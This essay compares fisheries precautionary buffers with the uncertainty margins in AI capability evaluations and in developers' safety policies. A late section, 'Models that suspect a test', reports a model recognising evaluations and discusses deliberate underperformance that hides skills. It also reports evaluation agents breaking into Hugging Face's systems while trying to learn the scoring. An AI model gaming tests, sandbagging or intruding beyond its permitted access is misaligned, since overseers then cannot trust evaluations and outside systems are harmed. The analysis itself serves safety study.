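Assessments that are unbiased on average across many stocks can still be wrong about one stock for years. In simulations by Wilberg and colleagues, errors in estimated stock size had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 from one year to the next. An error typically shrinks by half in about a year and a half at a correlation of 0.6, and in six or seven years at 0.9. The correlation was highest for slow-growing species and did not fall as the assessments accumulated data. People in a fishing port with one main stock would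 find it hard to distinguish an error that lasts most of a decade from bias.

### Too little precaution or too much

Critics disagree about whether fisheries managers are cautious enough. Abrams and colleagues argue that managers are not cautious enough with Antarctic toothfish in the Ross Sea. Toothfish grow slowly, and slow-growing stocks take longest to recover from mistakes. In the simulations by Wilberg and colleagues, heavily fished stocks of the fast-growing species roughly doubled, to near their target, within five years, and stocks of the medium species did so within 15. Stocks of the slow-growing species took more than 25 years to double.

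Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist, makes the opposite complaint. According to Cochrane's *A Response to Carl Walters*, Walters thinks that managers often take risk aversion to unnecessary extremes, which harms fishers. He would instead choose the control rule that gives the greatest expected benefit to a community of fishers who dislike risk.

Cochrane shares the concern but considers the precautionary approach common sense and blames its misuse. The approach's terms are vague enough for any group to interpret in its own favour, because guidance for all fisheries cannot specify how much uncertainty about a stock is needed before caution takes priority, or which outcomes count as undesirable. Cochrane also argues that conservationists, the tourist industry and competing fishing fleets have a stake and should count alongside fishers. To limit misuse, Cochrane recommends balanced participation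 in decisions and "truly independent peer-review".

The simulated flounder fishery partly supports both sides. The 15 per cent buffer reduced fishers' early catch by about a sixth, which matters to a crew with a boat to pay for, and the larger catches came decades later. Walters's method would account for that delay directly, while a P* of 40 per cent does not. But a rule chosen only for fishers would leave out everyone else who benefits from a larger stock, which in this case was almost a third larger with the buffer.

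## How far capability evaluations can be wrong

Given New England's experience with biased stock assessments, a developer borrowing the catch formula would want to know the direction of any bias in its test results as well as how much they vary. For AI, the dangerous bias is toward understating a model's capabilities. A test that overstates them triggers safeguards too early, which burdens the developer but is safe.

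Capability evaluations can go wrong in five main ways:

| Kind of error | How it arises | Scatter or bias | Effect on the apparent danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The test covers a limited number of tasks, attempts or people | Scatter | Too high or too low |
| Elicitation gap | Testers get less out of the model than a more skilled or better-equipped user could | Bias | Too low |
| Step from test to harm | Success in the test differs from success in the real world | Both | Often too high, but uncertain for the worst harms |
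| Ageing | Models and tools improve after the test | Mostly bias | Too low |
| Behaviour under test | The model acts differently because it is being tested | Bias | Too low if it holds back, too high if it games the scoring |

### Sampling error

In the invented release decision, the novices' success rate of 39 per cent was one percentage point below the danger point. If 100 novices had access to the model, the standard error is √(0.39 × 0.61 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 29 to 49 per cent. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point on each side would take about 9,100 novices.

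Some of the best-documented sampling errors in AI come from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR has each model attempt every task several times, then fits a curve to the results:

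**p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is h, because p is one-half when t equals h. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter.

METR calculates a confidence interval by re-estimating the horizon many times, each time drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data. The interval therefore shows how much the horizon might change with a different set of similar tasks.

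The newest models exceed the range of this measure, and METR has warned since May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, METR (2026) gave a qualitative judgement, calling the model "a substantial step above" an earlier one on tasks with checkable results. It based that judgement mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

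*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On a logarithmic scale, that interval implies a sigma of about 0.64, compared with the 0.5 that the Pacific council uses for well-studied fish. The true horizon could plausibly be more than five times the estimate, but is unlikely to be less than about two-fifths of it.

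The interval is so wide because the test has few hard enough tasks. As of January 2026, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. If a model succeeds at most of the shorter tasks, its results provide little evidence about where its success rate begins to fall. The error therefore grows as models become more capable, which is when a developer most needs a precise estimate.

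### Estimating the same models twice

West coast scientists measured sigma by comparing repeated assessments of the same fish stocks. The nearest AI equivalent is from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated some of its earlier horizons after adding 73 tasks, removing 15, revising 53 and switching to different testing software. The table gives 50 per cent horizons in minutes, with the newest models first. The last column shows each new interval converted to a sigma.

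| Model | First estimate | New estimate | New 95% interval | Change | Implied sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 | +11% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 | +55% | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 | +18% | 0.27 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 | +29% | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 | +7% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 | −57% | 0.39 |
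| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | −35% | 0.37 |

Applying the fisheries method to these seven pairs gives a sigma of about 0.30, or 0.17 without the two old GPT-4 models. METR's intervals imply an average sigma of 0.33, so its estimates disagreed slightly less than expected. Repeated fisheries assessments disagreed about twice as much as their standard errors implied.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because the two sets of tasks had 155 in common and the same organisation designed both tests, so the estimates share many of their errors. The intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, so they should be wider than the difference between estimates from two overlapping sets. Even so, the new estimate for the November 2023 GPT-4 fell below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

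The changes also followed a pattern. The estimates for all five newer models rose, by 23 per cent on average, and those for both older models fell. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new method also made progress look faster. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 165 days by the old method and every 131 days by the new one.

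In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made its curves slightly too flat, and this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR (2026) then tested how much its other choices mattered:

- **The shape of the curve.** Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.
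- **Public tasks.** About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changed most other models' by no more than 10 per cent. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the tasks.
- **Errors in human times.** METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. About 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the truth. Correcting for this noise might lower the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60.

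The first item means that, oddly, better performance on easy tasks can lower the estimated horizon. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures at easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which keeps it higher for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply.

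Most of these alternatives lower the 50 per cent horizon and raise the 80 per cent one. If they are closer to the truth, METR's headline figures overstate what models can do half the time and understate what they can do reliably. With the same model and test data, a developer that based its threshold on the 50 per cent horizon would then err toward caution, while one that used the 80 per cent horizon would err toward overshooting.

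*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, suggests that one of METR's methods makes its time horizons too short rather than too long. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and ignores those who failed. Counting the failures increases the estimated task lengths and raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14 per cent, but that assumes the errors are independent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

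An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor matters if the threshold is a fixed number of hours. It does little harm when a developer only compares a new model with an old one, because both horizons change by the same factor.

A logarithmic sigma also treats equal multiples as equal steps, which seems wrong for time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and estimated from the data how task difficulty rises with the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A single sigma for all models, like the one the Pacific council uses for all data-rich stocks, would hide this difference.

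### The elicitation gap

A test result depends on how the testers run the model, including the instructions, tools and number of steps they give it. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a more skilled or better-equipped user could draw out. It mainly leads tests to understate a model's abilities, because a poor setup can hide an ability but a good setup can rarely create one.

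The gap can be large even for the most capable models. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with the standard setup and 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". If 80 per cent had been a danger point, the standard setup would have wrongly placed the model almost 10 points below it. The gain of about 30 points may not carry over to other tasks, since a setup that suits one test may help less on another. A score of 100 per cent also doesn't show how much harder a test the model could have passed.

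When METR ran five models on the same tasks with both its old and its new software, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The horizon of o3 was 94 minutes on the old software and 78 on the new, and GPT-4o's was 9.2 and 6.0. Both models had significantly higher success rates on the old software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon on the new software, 164 minutes compared with 122, but that difference could be chance. With the larger set of tasks, the gap for o3 nearly disappeared, at 116 and 119 minutes.

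These comparisons measure only the gap between two setups that METR tried. METR usually chooses and adjusts a setup on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. The gap between these setups and the best possible one is unknown. Taking the better of two results is a sensible start, but it slightly overstates the model's capability when the difference is only noise.

In 2026, Folkerts and colleagues tested a dangerous capability by having AI agents attempt a simulated 32-step cyberattack on a corporate network, in a closed environment. Performance rose by up to 59 per cent when they let a model process 100 million tokens (units of text) instead of 10 million, and they saw no sign of levelling off. An attacker could do the same with more money and no special skill. A developer that tests with a small budget will therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

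Elicitation and sampling errors need different remedies, because running an evaluation more times reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for a poor elicitation setup.

### From a test score to real harm

A developer can measure precisely how well a model does on a test and still not know how much harm the model could help someone do. For example, written tests of biological knowledge are easy to run, but they don't measure whether someone could carry out the laboratory work that causing harm also requires.

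*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial that addressed part of this problem. Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either access to language models or only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that stood in for a dangerous workflow.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
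|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at the task with the largest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models did not measurably help people complete the whole workflow. The percentages represent only four people who completed it in one group and five in the other, too few for a reliable comparison. A standard calculation puts the ratio of the two completion rates between about 0.2 and 2.8. If the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

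More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so those results are more informative. The group with language models did better on four of the five. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with both a modest hindrance and a large benefit, and it implies a sigma of 0.32, close to the first figure for Pacific fish stocks.

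The trial suggests that written tests overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help novices in a laboratory. If so, the tests erred toward caution, but it is risky to rely on that. The trial provides little evidence about people who already have some training, and a determined group might try for longer than one summer. Later models may also help more.

Comparisons with ordinary work also suggest that tests overstate ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes trials of six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected METR horizons with data from inside AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure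 and 41 times Google's.

A factor of 33 would be much larger than any sampling error in METR's estimates, but it is an unreliable measure of the test's bias. Naam inferred the METR horizons from a separate index instead of using direct measurements, and the companies' own tasks may include some that no model or person could complete. Some gap is still likely, because METR's tasks are self-contained with clear criteria for success, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work.

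This applies to some dangerous uses more than others. Running a long laboratory project is messy, and the trial fits the general pattern. Finding a flaw in software is closer to METR's tasks, because an attacker can often check immediately whether an attempt worked.

The reliability an attacker needs also depends on the operation. An attacker who can retry easily may need a model that succeeds only one time in ten. For an operation that a single mistake would ruin, something like a 99 per cent horizon would be more relevant. METR (2026) estimated that measuring this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with faults in far fewer than 1 per cent of them, but it had about 230 tasks in all.

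### Where the limit lies

The other half of the problem is to decide what level of capability is too dangerous. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn developers' verbal thresholds into numbers that outsiders could check. For the misuse of AI, they begin with the expected harm from each way of attacking:

**Expected harm = N × P × h**

The expected harm per year from one type of attack is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, summed over all types of attack.

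For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was "too thin to support a quantitative floor", meaning a minimum threshold for all companies. They considered the method useful here mainly for identifying missing evidence. A developer worried about biological misuse therefore has an uncertain test score and no agreed number to compare it with. Nobody can yet defend a figure like the 40 per cent danger point in the invented trial.

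They did produce numbers for cyberattacks, but describe the inputs as their own illustrative judgements. Even the harm from cybercrime without AI is uncertain. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which implies a sigma of about 0.7. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, so the choice of source can change the starting point by a factor of 30.

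Multiplying uncertain quantities compounds their errors. If N, P and h each had an independent error with a sigma of 0.7, their product would have a sigma of 1.2. Better capability tests would reduce the uncertainty in P, and perhaps in N if AI lets attackers make more attempts, but not in h, the harm done by each successful attack.

The limit also depends on how the developer releases the model, so the same test score could be below the limit for one kind of release and above it for another. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through a company's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 if anyone can download the model, because users can then copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

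Developers' published thresholds also differ in what they measure. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind defines its threshold by additional expected harm, while OpenAI defines its by what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Fisheries managers disagree about the right harvest rate, but they agree that the OFL is measured in tonnes.

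For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the pace of progress instead of an estimate of harm. A developer would measure progress, work out the normal trend and check whether a new model breaks it. Progress is easier to quantify than harm, but the trend is also an estimate. METR's new set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though the models had not changed.

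*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods for modeling AI risks. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually list the ways a system might fail, but general-purpose AI has too many possible uses for a complete list. A risk model that omits a serious route to harm will make the limit too high. Other mistakes, such as overestimating how many people would attempt an attack, would make it too low. There is no strong reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

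### Results that go out of date

An evaluation describes one version of a model at one time. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. METR listed its first estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025 and one for Opus 4.6 six and a half months later, in February 2026. The estimated horizon more than tripled between the two models, from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 (the revised figure) to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

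The Pacific council allows for ageing assessments by raising sigma each year, which suits fish stocks because they can grow or shrink. AI capabilities, however, have mostly increased. If the best models' horizons double every 131 days, they grow by a factor of 2.6 in six months, and about ten weeks of growth equals an error of one sigma at 0.36. The developer should therefore first add the expected growth to the estimate, just as a biased stock assessment should be corrected first, and use sigma only for the uncertainty about that growth.

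The growth is hard to predict. In January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the longest 50 per cent horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at 12 hours and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. One forecast is little evidence of a general bias, but it shows that even a specialist's allowance for progress can look too small within months.

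The age of an evaluation result matters most when a developer uses it to judge a newer model or a later stage of training. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 dated from 23 September 2026 and concerned an early version. By the time they appeared on 9 November, METR was referring readers to a newer assessment based on much more information from inside Anthropic.

A model can also become more dangerous after its test without changing, as users find better tools and ways of instructing it. This begins to close the elicitation gap that the testers left. Defences can improve as well, which would raise the limit, so an old model's safety margin could shrink or grow.

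### Models that suspect a test

Some models now recognise signs that they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", published in December 2026, it reported that the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not how capable it is.

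A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use. A model that behaves better because it suspects a test will look safer than it is. In a capability evaluation, the worry is that a model deliberately performs badly, which would hide a dangerous skill. The 96 per cent figure does not establish that either happened, but it makes good behaviour in such tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

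Evaluations can also overstate a capability. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. An agent that knows the scoring can earn marks without doing the task, so its score overstates the skill the test was meant to measure. But the break-in was itself evidence of a dangerous capability that the score would not have captured.

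METR looks for this kind of cheating in its own tests, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts. Human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. This helps with inflated scores, but deliberate failures are harder to catch because they can look like ordinary ones.

Running more attempts does not reduce this kind of error, because the model may suspect a test in nearly all of them. A developer could compare attempts in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test with those in which it did not. But if the model mentioned this in 96 per cent of 500 attempts, only about 20 would be left in the second group, and the model may have suspected a test in some of those without giving any sign of it.

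## The margins in AI developers' policies and in the EU Code of Practice

Even a developer with perfect tests needs a margin if it tests only periodically, because a model in training improves between tests. Anthropic reasoned this way in September 2023, when it set a numerical buffer below its danger level, but it dropped the number 13 months later. Its newer policies, the frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the European Union's Code of Practice all call for caution near a threshold, but none expresses that caution as a probability.

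### A sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) grouped models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at the second level. A model would reach the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to pause training before a model's capabilities outgrew the safeguards.

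Anthropic would test for the next level each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, and it aimed for tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of concern. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train the same model without improved training methods. If a developer uses three times as much computing power, and better methods make each unit three times as productive, effective compute grows ninefold. Anthropic proposed to track it through a general measure of ability, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

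If the danger begins at an effective compute of 600 units, the test should trigger at 100. In the worst case, a model is tested at 99 units, just below the trigger, and continues training. The next test is due at 396 units, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 before 600. That margin let Anthropic keep training while it ran the new tests. If it had tested only at every sixfold increase, the second test would have come at 594 units, with almost no margin left.

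The buffer's size therefore came from the testing schedule. In fisheries terms, it allowed for an estimate going out of date. Anthropic gave no sigma for its tests and no overshoot probability. The only protection against error was the part of the buffer that growth had not used up, which could vary a lot. Suppose the error in locating the danger level had a sigma of 1.0 (an invented figure) on the logarithm of effective compute. A model caught at exactly 100 units would then have a 4 per cent chance of being past the true danger level, and one caught at 396 units a 34 per cent chance.

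Anthropic dealt with some other errors separately. It counted a model as dangerous if extra training, at less than 1 per cent of the original training cost, could make it so, which allowed for part of the elicitation gap. It also planned to test every three months, however much compute had grown, to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning. For higher safety levels, it expected that it might need to test at every doubling of compute or use a larger buffer.

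### The 50 per cent trigger

Anthropic gave a numerical trigger for only one of the two dangers, a model that could act and spread on its own. It listed five provisional tasks, such as finding a security flaw in a practice server, and planned to refine them so that each would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected developers to be able to improve a model easily once it had a 10 per cent success rate. The trigger was met if the model passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic described this 50 per cent mark as a conservative choice that implemented the safety buffer.

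Even a fairly unreliable model could trigger the alarm. If the tasks are equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeds in 6.7 per cent of attempts has an even chance of passing any one task, and therefore an even chance of passing at least three of the five and triggering the alarm. The chance of an alarm rises to 77 per cent at a success rate of 10 per cent, and to 99 per cent at a success rate of 20 per cent.

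But a low trigger does not necessarily provide a sixfold buffer. To tell whether it did, Anthropic would have had to know how success at these tasks rises with effective compute, and at what success rate the danger begins. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It had relied on observation and rough predictions because it could not make confident predictions with its techniques.

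### Which line was binding

A policy with a buffer has two lines, the test result that sets off the alarm and the danger level above it. People can disagree about which of them the developer has promised not to cross. The 2023 policy gave each line a different role. If a model set off the alarm and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would turn them on and continue. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate, with three possible results:

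- If the test had been too cautious, with a gap of more than sixfold, and the model was not close to the danger level, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and resume.
- If the model was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place.
- If the model was already past it, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the model and consider deleting it.

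Crossing the test line therefore obliged Anthropic to pause and investigate, but it had to stay paused only if the model had reached the danger level. This made the policy less strict than a promise to halt at a fixed test score. A buffer that the developer can cancel after an internal review gives little protection if the review has the same flaws as the test or if the company is in a hurry.

Anthropic's policy originally treated early signs of self-copying as a trigger for third-level safeguards. In October 2024, the second version of the policy turned that trigger into a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had come to believe that these capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards. The threshold was provisional, and the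 decision to change it may well have been correct. It resembles the widow rockfish decision, in which a change in the estimated limit mattered far more than the buffer. However, the Pacific council had separate scientists to recommend the new harvest rate, whereas Anthropic revised its threshold itself.

### From a number to "sufficiently far"

The second version also dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for "confident predictions about the precise buffer". The new rule required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each capability threshold. The policy kept a weaker requirement, that Anthropic's staff informally estimate how further scaling and research would change a model's test results. It also kept the fourfold testing interval, but allowed six months instead of three of other improvements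 between full rounds of tests.

When scientists cannot measure the error for a stock, Pacific fisheries managers assume a larger sigma, which widens the buffer. Anthropic instead removed the number. This was understandable, because nobody had checked whether the tests triggered at a sixfold distance, and a precise figure might have given false reassurance. Anthropic also thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, though it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. But without the number, outsiders could no longer check whether a model was inside the buffer.

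The longer interval had a better justification. Testing every three months had pushed staff to run evaluations often instead of improving them, and one round had finished three days late because staff were refining their methods. Some of the tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step. Better elicitation reduces a bias that more frequent testing would only repeat. But models change more between rounds when the interval is longer. At the recent rate of progress measured by METR, time horizons grow by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 2.6 in six.

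### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although it had not shown that the model was past the threshold. According to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons.

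This works as a margin rule because safeguards begin when the plausible range for a model's ability reaches the limit, even if the best estimate is still below it. A less precise test gives a wider range, so safeguards start earlier. ICES uses the same logic when it checks whether a fish stock is at least 95 per cent likely to be above its limit. Unlike ICES, Anthropic has not put a number on "confidently". Requiring 95 per cent certainty would allow a 5 per cent chance that the model is over the limit, while requiring 60 per cent would allow a 40 per cent chance.

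The same month, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy (2025) narrowed what third-level security had to protect against by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger from biological misuse was large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, which few employees could affect. The argument is reasonable, but the change shows that a developer can keep the same action threshold and still accept more risk by weakening the safeguards that begin there.

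OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it applied its biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to the Axios article *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

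Such decisions are becoming more common as models become too capable for the tests to show that they are below a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

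In September it said something similar about biology. Its 2025 models had been well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but for current models "the evidence is no longer certain", WDBO reported. A rule that triggers safeguards when danger is uncertain has worked as intended in such cases. But once a developer cannot rule out danger for any of its new models, the rule no longer separates the more dangerous ones from the rest.

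### Version 3 and the "strong argument"

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

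In a fisheries rule, this kind of ambiguity counts as a large sigma, and managers respond by lowering the action threshold. Anthropic had done something like that when it applied safeguards to Opus 4. It was still disappointed, because it had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, and an uncertain result made a weak public case.

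The newest version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current on 2 December. It has thresholds for four dangers:

- models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons;
- models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind;
- models with enough access and ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
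- models that automate or dramatically speed up research in sensitive fields, for now assessed only for AI research.

For each danger, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For the first danger, they should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate. Its board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

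A company can use an argument to account for errors that a simple formula misses. It can combine test results with evidence about safeguards, attackers and a model's behaviour, and explain why a particular test is likely to understate an ability. But nobody outside the company can work out beforehand what result would lead it to act. A control rule specifies that result in advance, when the choice does not yet delay a particular release.

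Outside review can make up for some of this. METR reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that that part did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Reviewers can find weak arguments, but they usually need access to private evidence to do so, and they have no agreed standard for how strong an argument has to be.

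### A threshold met by expectation

The threshold for automated AI research does contain numbers. According to Anthropic, a company crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A company also crosses it if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

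In August 2026 Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration factor below this threshold of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that the figures implied a factor of 1.97. As in the widow rockfish decision, the estimate was just under the limit. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would be 44 per cent if the estimate had a sigma of only 0.1, and 48 per cent if it had a sigma of 0.36.

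METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that they had not. Cotra read METR's separate public assessment of Anthropic's acceleration and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version.

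On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

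Counting expected progress provides a buffer against delay. Zinner notes that much of the evidence for acceleration lags, because the research behind a model is over by the time the model's test results appear. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it did not notice a significant acceleration until after it occurred. A rule that relied only on observed results would probably have triggered too late. But the size of this buffer depends on Anthropic's forecasts, some of which remain private, and Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it had in mind or when it expected them.

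It is also unclear whether this threshold is a limit or an action threshold set below a limit. METR's name for it suggests an early warning. Anthropic describes it as the point where AI starts to dramatically speed up its own development, and says that earlier thresholds with milder requirements might make sense. If the threshold is itself the limit, its only margin is the allowance for expected progress.

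Anthropic also clarified or revised the definition twice between February and November. In April it specified that it meant faster progress in AI overall, not more productive researchers. In July it ruled out cases where AI greatly speeds up research but the overall rate of progress stays constant or slows. Its reason for the second change was that progress is less likely to run out of control if it isn't accelerating. Still, it is hard to measure a buffer below a limit when the limit's definition changes as a company approaches it.

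Anthropic does not have to halt development when a model meets the threshold. It plans unusually ambitious security research, detailed monitoring of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published risk reports with outside review. It commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations. For example, if it has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

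### Whether the thresholds were promises

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

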